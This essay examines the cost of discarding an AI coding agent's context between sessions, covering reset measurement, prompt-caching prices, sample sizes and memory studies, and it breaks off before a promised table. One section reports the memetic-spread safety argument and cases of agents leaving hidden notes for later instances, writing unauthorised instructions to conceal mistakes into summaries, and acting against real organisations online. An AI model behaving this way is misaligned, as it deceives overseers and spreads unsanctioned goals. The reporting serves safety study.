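# What it costs to discard an AI agent's context between sessions

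## What is lost when context is discarded, and why anyone would discard it

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by reading files, running commands, searching the web or sending messages. It works step by step until it finishes a task or gives up. An agent learns much of what it needs to know about a task while working on it, and its developers have to decide how much of that to keep when the work stops. In one design, called ephemeral context, nothing carries over to later runs by default. Some safety researchers propose discarding context, at least from time to time, so that bad goals cannot build up in an agent after its release. Companies have mostly chosen to keep it. *DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting corrupted memories, describes persistent memory as a standard component of the agents that companies now deploy, such as coding assistants,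 web-browsing agents and personal assistants.

### What a session holds

A language model's abilities lie in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The weights normally stay fixed after release, so an agent that spends a week on a company's code has the same weights on Friday as on Monday. Anything it learned during the week has to be stored somewhere else.

The context window is the text a model can read at once, measured in tokens (pieces of words). While an agent works, the window holds the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, the files the agent has opened, the output of its commands and the model's own earlier steps. The harness is the software around the model that runs the tools, manages the context and starts sessions. A session is one continuous run that starts with an empty or prepared context.

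Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) built a stripped-down harness for *Mind Viruses* that wakes an agent with a start prompt, allows it a set number of turns and then wipes the conversation. By default the agent's workspace contains an empty memory file that the agent can write to and a "soul" file, whose text the harness copies into the agent's standing instructions each session. Between sessions, the agent keeps only what is in these files and any others on its disk. The design follows OpenClaw, a popular harness for autonomous agents, so it resembles a setup in real use.

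Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a failing payment test. Over an hour, the agent reads thirty files and tries two repairs that break something else. The user mentions that nobody may touch the currency module this month, so the agent settles on a third repair that works around it. When the session ends, the repaired code and anything else the agent wrote to disk remain. The agent loses what it learned from the thirty files, the record of the failed attempts, the user's remark about the currency module, and the reason the third repair looks so roundabout.

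A later session can recover some of this more easily than the rest. It can reread the files, which takes tokens and time, and it can perhaps guess from the code why the repair took such an odd form. It may well repeat the failed attempts, because nothing recorded them, and only the user still knows about the remark on the currency module. Re-onboarding is the work of teaching a fresh session what an earlier one knew, and the user has to do part of it.

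Discarding context also loses what an agent has worked out about its task. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, notes that the agent has to repeat the computation next time and may fail to work it out again. He compares such an agent to a person with dense anterograde amnesia, who keeps old skills but cannot form new memories. That person could do simple office work from written instructions, but would never learn that two fields on a form tend to get swapped. A supervisor could add that warning to the instructions, and then each new one as it came up, which Herd says agent developers reportedly find maddening. The comparison best fits an agent that has no notes. An agent that can leave itself a file, as in the *Mind Viruses* harness, is closer to a patient with a notebook, and how much the notebook helps depends on what goes into it.

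### Three spans of forgetting

How much an agent loses depends on how long the work lasts and on who comes back to it. The shortest span is a single long task, such as a large programming job or investigation, which can produce more text than the context window holds. The harness must then drop or shorten some of the context before the work is done. The task can fail as a result, because the agent may repeat a step, contradict an earlier decision or miss a requirement given in the first hour.

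The next span is the time between tasks on one project. The same agent, or another instance of the same model, returns to the same code a day later with a different request. Nobody needs the transcript of the finished task, but much of what the agent learned during it would still be useful, such as where things are, how to run the tests, and which approaches the team dislikes. When that context is discarded, the agent typically has to repeat work.

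The third is between a person's conversations with an assistant, which may have no project in common. The context that might carry over is facts about the person, such as preferences, circumstances, old requests and corrections. Forgetting them seldom makes an answer fail outright, but the person has to explain things again. It also means the assistant keeps no record of them, which some people will consider an advantage.

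Herd compares the techniques for bridging these gaps to kinds of human memory. Summarising the state of a task resembles working memory, storing records and fetching the relevant ones later resembles episodic memory, and further training that alters the weights resembles the slow acquisition of knowledge and skill. He expects summaries to raise fewer worries than the other two about lasting changes in an agent's beliefs. In April 2025 he knew of no agent that used such systems to direct its own long-term learning, because agents then were not competent enough to decide what to keep. If persistent memory is now as standard as *DriftGuard* reports, that limit on self-directed learning has weakened considerably.

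### Compaction and two kinds of reset

Even within a single span, a harness can discard more or less context. Compaction replaces the older part of a running context with a summary so the same session can continue. A reset clears the context and starts a new session. Before a reset, the harness may have the agent write a short handoff note for the next session. In one experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues, for instance, the harness warned agents of a coming wipe and gave them one last turn to write in their memory files. Or the harness may carry nothing over, so the new session starts with only its standing instructions and the user's request.

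In practice, compaction and a reset with a note differ fairly little. *Towards deployment-time misalignment continuation evals*, a 2026 proposal for testing whether models go along with misbehaviour they inherit, treats compaction as a kind of handoff in which a new model receives a summary of the work so far. Either way, a short text, usually written by the model, replaces a long one. The model that continues the work loses whatever the summary leaves out and takes its errors as fact.

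Even a reset that carries over no context leaves files behind. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes stored memory from ordinary files, and a policy on forgetting should too. In the paper's set-up, stored memory, which is saved outside the context window, enters the agent's context automatically in every session. An ordinary file on the same machine affects a later session only if the agent happens to find and open it. Deleting the memory store therefore still lets earlier sessions influence later ones through files, though more slowly.

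### The safety argument for forgetting

The case for discarding context on safety grounds rests on a worry about what else travels along these channels. In 2025 Alex Mallen set it out in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*; Redwood Research is a non-profit organisation that works on AI safety. "Misaligned" here describes an AI system that pursues goals its developers or users did not ask for and would not endorse. The argument goes roughly like this:

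1. A model behaves well almost everywhere, but in rare circumstances one instance of it takes up an unwanted goal. In Mallen's example, an AI system dislikes some aspect of how its developer treats the welfare of AI systems.
2. Mostly the instance does nothing much about this. Occasionally it writes a prominent note into a store that later instances will read, to make them more inclined to act on the same concern.
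3. Later instances read the note, and some of them adopt the goal and write notes of their own.
4. Goals that involve long-term influence have an advantage in this process, since an instance that holds one has a reason to pass it on. An instance that only wants to finish its present task has none.
5. A disposition that was rare at release thus becomes common and consistent. In the worst case it grows strong enough to motivate an attempt to take power over the developer, for example by secretly corrupting the data for the next model.

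Mallen calls this memetic spread, by analogy with ideas that pass from person to person. He argues that tests before release are a poor guard against it because the disposition hardly ever shows at that point. A developer could build an artificial memory store as large as a real one, but would struggle to reproduce the long chain of writing, reading and keeping that shapes a real store over months of use. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post on agents that keep learning after release, adds that even a good artificial store makes each audit more expensive, and that repeating the audits during deployment takes a lot of resources. The same post notes that, until recently, whatever a model concluded during a chat vanished when the chat closed.

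Discarding context keeps the second step from leading to the third. If every session starts from weights the developer tested and a context the developer prepared, an odd conclusion the agent reaches on Tuesday can't carry over to Wednesday. Mallen lists periodic memory deletion among several countermeasures, but not among those he singles out as likely to reduce much of the risk with minor drawbacks.

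His account of long-term memory includes text and numerical databases, shared codebases, workplace chat and periodic retraining on recent events. He treats the working memory that an agent uses within a single task as separate, so his argument applies mainly to forgetting between tasks and between conversations, and a summary written halfway through one job would be a minor concern. A policy that clears the memory store but leaves a shared codebase in place would address only part of what worries him.

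The fourth step seems the most open to dispute. In a comment on the Alignment Forum copy of *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, a reader objected that selection among text memories is weaker and more benign than selection in training, so if training did not produce a power-seeking model, notes probably won't either. On this view, shared memory is more likely to lead to sloppy work and cheating on tests in the near term, because training already produces those faults. Mallen replied that a dangerous goal can appear without being selected for, and might come from an unusually ambitious assignment or from reflection. Mallen added that an agent in real use has more reason to think ahead than one in a training exercise, because its work persists and later instances can affect the same project. The commenter granted some of this but still doubted that text notes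 could turn a model with fixed weights into a schemer. If the commenter is right, the extreme outcome is much less likely, but the spread of ordinary bad habits through notes remains a practical problem.

### From speculation to reported cases

Mallen called the risk "currently speculative", noting that nobody had seen a clear example and that it was uncertain what medium the goals would spread through. In Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, he later described spread during deployment as the most plausible near-term route to an AI system that consistently works against its developers. He still thought it quite unlikely with current models, given their poor reliability, stealth and long-term planning. Of the company safety documents he looked at, only Anthropic's risk report for its Claude Mythos model discussed the danger explicitly.

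Mallen cites the case of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which for a time often called itself "MechaHitler" in public posts on X. He interprets this as a stray character trait that spread through the posts themselves. If so, a rule against stored memory would not have stopped it, because it spread over the open internet.

In July 2026, according to Das and colleagues, OpenAI agents in separate runs of a cybersecurity evaluation used an internal package registry as a message board, where later agents read and built on notes that earlier ones had left. That same month, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that agents in 10 of 122 runs of one cyber exercise had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. *Towards deployment-time misalignment continuation evals* reports that an agent's misaligned goals in that exercise lasted through several compactions,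 and that the summaries may have carried false assumptions forward. This counts somewhat against the idea that working memory within one task is the safe kind. Das and colleagues also cite reports of an early Claude model that left hidden notes for future instances of itself, and of OpenAI models that wrote unauthorised instructions into their own compaction summaries, including instructions to conceal mistakes.

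OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) supports a different part of the argument, that testing before release has limits. During internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks, the company saw failures its existing evaluations had missed, and it paused access. The published summary attributes the failures to the model's persistence and does not mention memory between sessions.

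Das and colleagues also tested the middle part of Mallen's argument directly. They gave one session a misaligned goal in its instructions but no way to act on it. They then ran a second session with normal instructions, an unrelated task and the first session's memory. The second session carried out the goal in 58% of runs when the first had received it explicitly, and in 18% when the first had received only a set of values. Removing the memory tool lowered the rate, but not to zero, because some agents used files instead. The researchers claim only that such inheritance can happen. Because they planted the misalignment, the experiment doesn't estimate how often an unwanted goal would arise by itself, and the emergence of such a goal is the first step of Mallen's argument and the one with the least evidence.

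Papadopoulos and colleagues deliberately bred self-spreading ideas and released them among agents with wiped contexts. They judge the danger "real but currently limited". A brief warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune, and they found attempts to spread such ideas on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but none that were very successful.

Forgetting therefore offers only partial protection, against a danger whose frequency nobody has measured. Users have to explain things twice, whoever buys the tokens pays to re-onboard the agent, and a developer that discards context may lose customers to rivals whose agents remember. Any safety benefit would go largely to people who never use the agent. How much usefulness would be lost in exchange for this protection, and who would bear that loss?

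## How to measure the cost of a reset

The cost of a reset is the difference between how the next piece of work goes with the earlier context and how it goes without it. In ordinary use, each job runs only with the context or only without it, so a developer has to run the same job both ways from the same starting point to measure the difference.

### Running the same task twice

For a coding agent that works through one task after another on the same project, the procedure goes like this:

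1. Let the agent finish a session, and save a copy of the project exactly as the session left it.
2. Produce whatever memory the policy under test allows, such as a handoff note, before anyone reveals the next task.
3. Restore the saved copy and run the next task with that memory in the context.
4. Restore the same copy again and run the same task with no memory.
5. Repeat both runs several times, average each side, and subtract.

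Li, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *CoReMem*, a memory system for agents that do successive coding tasks, write the result as

E[y(m)] − E[y(no memory)]

where y is any outcome of the next task, m is the memory, and E is the average over repeated runs. The averaging is necessary because the same model often solves a task on one attempt and fails it on the next. If y is success, a positive difference is what the reset loses. If y is a count of steps or tokens, memory helps when the difference is negative, and the reset costs the same amount with the sign reversed.

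A real reset doesn't change the project's files, so the no-memory run should start from the saved copy, which includes the earlier session's edits. Otherwise, the measured cost includes the loss of those edits, which the policy would never discard. Some earlier studies don't match a real reset because they restored the project to its original state between tasks or scored a memory on the task that produced it.

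The same design works for forgetting over other spans. To study resets partway through a long task, *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) interrupted coding agents at fixed points in 75 tasks and saved the unfinished project at each point. A successor agent then took over with the project files alone, or with the files plus a raw record of the earlier work, a summary, or structured notes. Three successor models were each tested under all four conditions at 181 takeover points, for 724 runs per model. With any of the three kinds of record, the successors took 20–59% fewer steps at the median than with files alone, but the effect on the share of tasks solved was smaller and varied by model. For forgetting between conversations, the next task can be a question that only an earlier chat answers.

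### Two control arms

Comparing runs with and without memory doesn't show how much the memory missed or whether its content caused any improvement. A third run with the full history in context helps show how much it missed. If that run does much better than the run with the handoff note, much of the loss comes from a poor note, and a better one might recover it.

Models do not always score best with the full history. *MemDelta* (Wang, 2026) tested three models on questions about roughly fifty past chat sessions, around 115,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 70% correctly with the whole history and 56% when software fetched only the passages that seemed relevant. Claude Sonnet answered 14% correctly with the whole history and 45% with fetched passages. Its score on the whole history was low partly because it often replied that the conversation contained no such information. A developer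 who tested only Sonnet with the full history would conclude that keeping past context is nearly worthless.

The other control arm is a real memory from the wrong project. Li and colleagues gave some runs a correctly formatted note that their agent had written about a different code repository, so its content was useless for the task. If that note helps as much as the right one, the gain comes from something incidental, such as the extra instructions around it. If it hurts performance, the drop is a rough measure of the harm a misfiled or outdated memory would do in use. Wang's equivalent, a random selection of old text, scored 3.2%, compared with 2.2% for no memory and 47.2% for fetched passages, so the content clearly mattered there.

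Everything else has to stay the same across the arms, including components that seem unimportant. Wang compared Mem0, a commercial memory system, with simple fetching of old passages on 88 questions, and Mem0 scored 72.7% to the simple method's 61.4%. Wang then changed only the embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that software can find similar passages, and the simple method rose to 73.9%. A reader who saw only the first comparison would have credited Mem0's design with an eleven-point gain that the simple method could match with a better embedding model.

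### What to count

For coding work, the usual measure of success is the resolve rate, the share of tasks whose hidden tests pass on the agent's solution. The number of steps, or agent turns, measures effort. A few very long runs can pull the average number of steps well above the median. Both are worth reporting, because the median describes a typical run and the total bill depends on the average.

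Wall-clock time should have its own column, because steps vary in length and writing a memory can take longer than using it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure wall-clock time. In Wang's test, Mem0 took about two hours and more than a thousand model calls to process one user's history.

Human time is the hardest to measure. Wang and Li and colleagues ran their tests with no user present, so their figures leave out the time a person spends explaining the project again. In a live trial, a developer could log how often users repeat something they said in an earlier session, and how long it takes the agent to do anything useful. I expect this to be the largest cost in many settings, for price reasons that the next part explains.

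Finally, the token count has to include the tokens used to write and fetch the memory. On one of the models that Li and colleagues tested, the working model used about as many tokens per session with a memory system called ReasoningBank (32.5K) as without memory (32.2K). The memory system itself used another 35.0K, so total use roughly doubled, which a count of only the working model's tokens would miss.

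### Prompt caching and price weights

Token totals also mislead because tokens have very different prices. A model retains nothing between requests, so the harness sends the whole context again with every message, as Anthropic explains in the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code. Without some shortcut, running an agent for fifty turns would mean paying for its first file fifty times.

Prompt caching makes it cheaper to reread context. When a model reads text, it computes intermediate results that it uses to refer back to the text. The provider stores these results for the unchanged opening part of the context, and the next request reuses them at a discount. In OpenAI's example of ten requests with the same opening, caching reduces the total cost of processing that opening from ten times the price of reading it once to 2.15 times. The match must be exact from the first token onward,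 so when a harness compacts its context, much of the cache is lost and writing the new version adds to the cost.

With these discounts, a fair count weights each kind of token by its price relative to fresh input:

weighted tokens = fresh input + 1.25 × cache writes + 0.1 × cache reads + 5 × output

These were the standard weights for five-minute cache entries on most of Anthropic's models in late 2026. Anyone who uses the formula should check current prices, because the weight on cache reads is falling. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists it as 0.05 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.025 for Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists it as 0.1 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.05 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

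The weights change the token count a great deal. Li and colleagues report about 383K raw tokens per task for one model on a standard coding benchmark, but 24.7K once they allow for caching. Usage reports can also make the count misleading, because Anthropic's interface puts cached tokens in separate fields. He (2026) notes in *Context engineering* that the plain input figure leaves them out, so the context appears to shrink whenever the cache works.

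### When a reset pays for itself in tokens

Suppose an agent has 150K tokens of context, all cached. Each later turn rereads them at a weight of 0.1, which uses 15K weighted tokens. A fresh session could do the remaining work with 50K tokens of context, using 5K weighted tokens a turn. The reset therefore saves 10K weighted tokens on each later turn.

Against that, the fresh session first has to rebuild its 50K of context. Say it takes ten turns of exploring, in which the context grows from almost nothing to 50K and so averages 25K, and the agent writes 2K tokens of output in total. The bill for re-onboarding is:

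- writing 50K tokens to the cache, at 1.25: 62.5K
- reading an average of 25K tokens on each of ten turns, at 0.1: 25K
- writing 2K tokens of output, at 5: 10K

That comes to a one-time cost of 97.5K weighted tokens. The reset saves 10K a turn, so it breaks even in the tenth turn of work after the exploring ends. New text the agent reads after that point costs the same either way, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Keeping the long context is cheaper if the task has only five turns left, but the reset is much cheaper if it has fifty.

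Cheaper cache reads favour the long context, because they shrink the saving on each turn much faster than they shrink the cost of starting again. The same example at the three current weights gives:

| Weight on cache reads | Example models | One-off cost of the reset | Saving per turn | Pays for itself in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Astra | 97.5K | 10K | turn 10 |
| 0.05 | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra | 85K | 5K | turn 17 |
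| 0.025 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 78.75K | 2.5K | turn 32 |

A reset policy worked out under the old prices may now reset too often. But if a harness starts every session with the same standing instructions, those may already be in the cache. If 10K of the 50K tokens are cached, the one-off cost in the first row falls to 86K and the reset pays for itself a turn earlier.

The comparison changes once the cache expires. By default, according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, an entry lasts five minutes from the start of the last request that used it. Resuming the 150K context the next morning therefore means writing all of it to the cache again, which takes 187.5K weighted tokens. The reset takes 97.5K, so it is cheaper by 90K immediately and remains cheaper on every later turn.

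OpenAI also sells cache entries that last at least twelve hours, at a write weight of 2.5. For a 150K context, the longer lifetime adds 187.5K to the cost of writing, the same as writing the context again the next morning. It saves money only if the user returns after two or more long gaps within the twelve hours. Someone who stops work at six in the evening and resumes at nine the next morning has been away for fifteen hours, longer than the guaranteed lifetime.

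Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 per million input tokens, so the 97.5K tokens in the example cost about 20 cents. If a user's time is worth $60 an hour, that equals twelve seconds of it. A reset that makes the user spend even one minute on explanations therefore costs more in the user's time than in tokens.

The weakest assumption in the calculation is that the fresh session does the remaining work as well as the old one would have. If a failed task takes a person half an hour to put right, it costs $30 at the same rate. A reset that raises the failure rate by one percentage point then adds an expected loss of 30 cents, which is more than the whole token cost of re-onboarding. A reset could also lower the failure rate, since some models do worse with a long context, as Sonnet did in Wang's test. The success rate therefore matters most, but it is also the outcome that takes the most runs to measure.

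### How many pairs a study needs

*REM* (Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives coding agents records of earlier runs, and compares 297 pairs of runs with and without memory. In 265 pairs, both runs succeeded or both failed, so those pairs don't show which is better. Only the run with memory succeeded in 20 pairs, and only the run without it succeeded in 12. The success rate was therefore higher with memory by 8 pairs in 297, or 2.7 percentage points.

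McNemar's test, the usual one for paired data like this, uses only the 32 pairs that disagree. If memory made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 12 would occur about 22% of the time. The result is therefore well short of significance at the conventional 5% level. By my arithmetic, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to +6.4 points, so the data are roughly as compatible with forgetting helping slightly as with it hurting by five points.

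How many pairs would settle it? The standard approximation for a test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning that it detects a real effect of the assumed size four times in five, is

pairs needed ≈ 7.84 × (share of pairs that disagree) ÷ (difference)²

The share of pairs that disagree is 32/297, or 0.108, and the difference is 8/297, or 0.027. With unrounded values, the test needs about 1,160 pairs, roughly four times as many as Chen and colleagues ran. The difference is squared in the formula, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many pairs. Detecting the one-point difference that mattered in the cost example above would take around 8,400.

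Even these numbers are optimistic. Chen and colleagues reached 297 pairs by running the same 99 tasks three times. Repeats average out random variation in the model's performance on each task, but they don't reduce the error that comes from the choice of tasks. Tasks from the same project also tend to succeed or fail together. Li and colleagues account for this by resampling whole chains of related tasks when they compute confidence intervals, which is safer. Comparing steps or tokens usually takes fewer runs than comparing resolve rates, because every pair provides a measurement, not just the few where one run succeeds and the other fails. Largely for this reason, Chen and colleagues emphasize their cost savings more than their gain in resolve rate.

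A non-significant result does not show that discarding context is harmless. When Wang compared Mem0 with the better version of simple fetching on 88 questions, the p-value was 1.0, but the 90% interval ran from −10.8 to +8.4 points, so the test could not rule out a difference of several points in either direction. A developer who wants to claim that forgetting is harmless should choose the largest loss it would accept, then test whether the actual loss is smaller. With the same rate of disagreement as in Chen and colleagues' runs, and no true difference, showing that the loss is under three points would take about 740 pairs.

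### Common errors

One error is to compare a reset with an oracle memory, meaning a memory that the experimenters already know to be relevant. Some benchmarks label the earlier run that bears on each task and give it to the agent. A deployed agent has to find the right record itself, and the retrieval method of Chen and colleagues picked the labelled one for only about two-thirds of tasks. Comparing a reset with an oracle therefore overstates the loss relative to any memory the developer could build. The oracle is still useful as an upper bound. If even the right record doesn't help, a reset loses little. The same error is harder to notice when whoever writes the memory has already seen the next task or the results of its hidden tests.

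Another error is to use independent tasks, where remembering one doesn't help with the next. Many coding benchmarks are collections of unrelated problems, so a reset will seem to have no cost on them even if it has one in practice. Li and colleagues separate task boundaries where the next task touches files that earlier tasks changed from those where it doesn't, and 54 of their 96 boundaries were of the first kind. Reporting the two groups separately shows whether the average hides a real cost. Wang's benchmark errs in the other direction, because almost nothing except the old conversations could supply the answers, and the score without memory was 2.2%. The most relevant sample for a policy is a run of consecutive tasks from the developer's own records, which preserves the real links between them.

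The last error is to train only the model that has memory. Li and colleagues report a headline increase in resolve rate from 21.0% to 25.7%, but this compares an untrained model without memory to a trained model with it, as they openly state. Their more detailed analysis isolates the effect relevant to a reset: memory adds 2.3 percentage points when the model is trained in both cases. Roughly half of the headline gain therefore comes from training, and a developer that discarded all context could probably keep much of it. The trained model also solved 4.5 percentage points more than the untrained one on a benchmark of separate problems, where neither had memory.

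## What a coding agent must relearn at the start of each session

A coding agent that starts with an empty context has a task description and the project's files. Before it can make sensible changes, it has to find the relevant code, work out how to run the tests, and learn the team's conventions. An earlier session had already done this work, so how much is lost in the reset depends on how much of it the new session can redo from the files alone, and how quickly.

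### Finding the right files

Coding agents spend most of their actions finding and reading code. In *Can Coding Agents Solve Repository-Level Issues with Rendered Code?* (2026), a simple agent used 40.1% of its actions to read files and 31.0% to search for them. When the experimenters told it where in the code to start, those shares fell to 19.2% and 16.7%, and running tests became its main activity. Much of the exploring therefore happened because the agent didn't know where to work. Even when given a location, the agent reread the code early on to check that the location was right.

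*LLM Agents Can See Code Repositories* (2026) traces a run in which an agent had to change the coordinates code in astropy, a Python library for astronomy. The agent listed the top-level folder, then ran a keyword search over the whole project, which returned pages of mostly irrelevant matches. It took eight of its 17 steps to identify the key files, and by then its context held about 25K tokens of low-value text. A second agent, which could query a map of the code's structure, found them in two steps. It finished in 12 steps and used 96,816 tokens, compared with 143,558 for the first. The difference of about 47K is nearly twice the 25K, probably because the harness resends the whole context at every later step. Both agents produced a correct repair, so in this case the first agent's unfamiliarity with the code increased tokens and time but didn't prevent success.

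That is a single example, but larger studies have had similar results. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) reviews several studies that followed agents step by step. One found that agents spend more of their activity navigating the repository than writing the repair, and that failed runs were 12–82% longer than successful ones. Another found that locating the bug was the main bottleneck.

A coding agent's searches give it a short list of places to look. In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026), agents mentioned about 50 different files per task and opened 6.5 of them. They almost always chose the next file to open from names that had already come up in the session. A reset leaves the files in place but deletes the list, so the agent has to rebuild it in the next session.

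Nearly half of the tasks in that study came from Django, a web framework that models have probably seen many times in training. A fresh session in a company's private code lacks that advantage, so published figures may understate how much work it must do to learn the code.

How long an agent explores before its first edit also varies by model. In *CrossSWE* (2026), which tests agents on changes that span several repositories, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 tended to find the relevant code and start editing early. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash explored for longer, without consistently better results. Developers can measure this in their own agents using the metric from *RepoMirage* (2026), the share of a run's steps that come before the first edit.

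A developer can also make exploration cheaper without keeping any memory. In *Cost-Effective Repository Exploration for Agentic Issue Localization*, Al Awad (2026) compared cheaper models with the best explorer he tested at finding relevant files. The cheaper models used 84–95% fewer tokens and 41–88% less time, and kept 78–94% of the best explorer's score on whether a correct file appeared among the first three suggestions. If an expensive model then does the repair, a reset means repeating a short search with a cheap model and occasionally following a wrong lead.

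### Running the tests

An agent starting a fresh session can usually work out the test command from the project's configuration files, or by trying the standard one. Learning that the standard command is a bad idea takes longer. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) tested agents on opshin, a compiler whose full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. The repository's AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for coding agents, warns about the slow suite.

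Claude Code started the full test suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the warning, 2.44 times with the warning file in its context, and 1.67 times with a small wiki it could consult. Attempts took about 45 minutes without the warning and 34 minutes with it in either form. Khatri treats this pattern as exploratory because he found it after the fact and on only five tasks. OpenAI's Codex showed no such effect. On a project with a fast test suite, the instructions made Claude slightly slower.

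Project-specific tools are harder to discover than test commands. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) found that agents almost never used such tools unless the instruction file mentioned them. Agents ran uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file named it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. They used repository-specific tools 2.5 times per task when the file named them and fewer than 0.05 times when it did not.

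That didn't seem to hurt success much, as the later comparison of instruction files shows. But hidden tests check only whether the code works. A patch that passes them can still break the team's naming rules, bypass its preferred tools or duplicate an existing function, which reviewers then have to fix. The resolve rate therefore misses most of what a team loses when an agent starts a session without the team's conventions.

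### What the repository does not contain

Some facts are not in the repository, so an agent cannot find them by exploring it. Muku (2026) built a small test of this in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, using a sandbox project with two authentication backends that exported the same function. The team had approved only one, and nothing in the code showed which. One session recorded the decision in memory, and a later session had to choose a backend to import.

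The later session chose the wrong backend in all five runs without the memory and the correct one in all five runs with it. The result was the same for Claude Opus 4.8 and the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Without the memory, the agents called the choice "a genuine tie" and guessed.

A better model still can't infer a decision that left no trace in its inputs, so this part of the harm from forgetting won't shrink as models improve. The exact percentages are less meaningful. An agent guessing between two options should be right about half the time, and would get ten out of ten wrong by luck only about once in a thousand tries. Both models probably leaned towards the same backend for some incidental reason, such as its name, while the team in the scenario had approved the other one. If the team had approved the backend the models favoured, the agents without memory might have made no mistakes.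 With only five runs per model, even a perfect record is compatible with a true error rate of around 40%. Muku describes his smaller experiments as pilots and says he constructed the scenarios by hand.

The experiment also doesn't show that the fact has to be in an agent's memory store. A comment in the code or a line in an instruction file should have worked as well, provided the next session read it. It matters that somebody wrote the decision down precisely. In another of Muku's experiments, one agent renamed a data field while a second agent, working in its own copy of the project, wrote code that used the old name. Opus failed in all 15 runs with no warning and in all 15 with a vague warning that a teammate might be editing the file. It succeeded in all 15 when it received the exact change in advance, together with a plan for merging the work. The plan was more specific than the vague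 warning but also arrived earlier, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of detail.

The files also don't record failed attempts. In the interrupted-task experiment discussed earlier, KC and Budathoki found that a takeover required the most work when the first agent had already seen a test fail and edited the code in response. A successor that had only the files needed a median of 122 to 191 recorded events, depending on the model, to finish the task. It could see the edit, but not which test had failed or why the first agent had changed that line. Records of the earlier work raised the share of tasks solved from this point by up to 12.9 percentage points for one model and 19.4 for another.

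### What a note from the last task saves

CoReMem gives the most detailed account so far of which parts of a finished session are worth keeping. Li and colleagues tested it on ChainSWE, a benchmark of 100 chains of real issues. In each chain, the agent fixes one issue after another in the same project, and every session starts from the files the previous one left. They used half the chains for training. The other half contained 96 transitions from one task to the next.

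The first experiments tested four existing ways of carrying memory forward. One gives the agent the recent part of its full history. Mem0 extracts facts, MemOp keeps a guidebook for each repository, and ReasoningBank stores general strategies learned from past runs. The table shows the results for Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open model. Token counts account for caching and include the tokens each memory system used.

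| Memory | Resolve rate | Steps per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0% | 35.1 | 32.2K |
| Full history | 22.4% | 32.6 | 39.0K |
| Mem0 | 21.5% | 35.9 | 68.7K |
| MemOp | 23.4% | 33.5 | 50.4K |
| ReasoningBank | 25.2% | 34.3 | 67.5K |
| CoReMem note, untrained model | 23.4% | 31.8 | 32.4K |
| CoReMem note, trained model | 25.7% | 29.2 | 28.5K |

None of the four existing forms reduced both steps and total tokens on this model. Li and colleagues present this as a general failing of existing memory, but full history, the simplest option, reduced both on three of the six models in their own results. It cut steps by 26% and tokens by 13% on Qwen3.5-9B, by 15% and 10% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and by 9% and 2% on Gemma-4-31B. The three purpose-built memory systems used more total tokens than no memory on every model. ReasoningBank raised the resolve rate on the 27B model almost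 as much as the trained version of CoReMem did, but used more than twice as many tokens. That may be worthwhile for a user who cares mainly about success.

To design their own memory, Li and colleagues gave the next session the whole record of the previous one, then removed one kind of content at a time and ran the task again. If the next session took more steps without a certain kind of content, that content was worth keeping. Their findings, for tasks that touched files an earlier task had changed:

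- Removing the commands the agent had run cost a median of two steps.
- Removing the repository content it had read cost a median of one step.
- Test commands with their exit codes (the number that shows whether a command succeeded) saved a median of one step more than the full test output.
- Removing the agent's written reasoning cost no steps and saved about 1,100 tokens.
- Removing the body of the code changes also cost no steps, presumably because the next session can read the changes in the files.

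The useful content was mostly where to look and what to run, so CoReMem limits its note to ten lines, which the agent writes in its final turn. The note for one task in flake8-simplify, a Python style checker, was 889 characters long. It included the file the agent had changed, with line numbers, the exact test commands and their exit codes, and the fact that the project keeps its rules in one folder with a file for each kind of code element.

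Notes like this were 6% as long as the full record (1,056 characters against 17,320) and gave the same median saving in steps. That saving was two steps on tasks that typically took about 23, and it appeared only when the next task touched files that an earlier one had changed. The share of the saving that the notes kept is very uncertain, with an interval from half to double.

Li and colleagues also looked for steps in which the trained model used a file name or command that appeared in the note and nowhere earlier in the session. They excluded anything that runs without the note also reached in their first eight steps. About 3.5% of steps qualified, compared with 1.6% expected by chance. These steps clustered late in the session, when the agent was running tests. Early on, the agent opened the files that the note named, but agents without a note mostly opened the same files soon too. On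 these projects, an agent starting fresh finds most file locations within a few steps, but it seems to take longer to recover the test commands.

CoReMem's format excludes the kind of fact used in Muku's experiment. It instructs the agent to record a fact about the repository only if a command showed it or it appears in a file. A user's remark that nobody may touch the currency module this month would not qualify. The note helps the agent recover faster what it could find in the repository anyway, so its modest savings are weak evidence of how much is lost when an agent forgets what people said.

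### Separating the note from the training

CoReMem's main reported gain in resolve rate, the difference between the first and last rows of the table, comes about half from the note and half from the training.

The note and the training together cut steps by 17% and total tokens by 11%. The note alone cut steps by 10% and left total tokens unchanged.

Li and colleagues also ran the same 27B model on SWEContextBench, a separate set of paired tasks, and there they report all four combinations:

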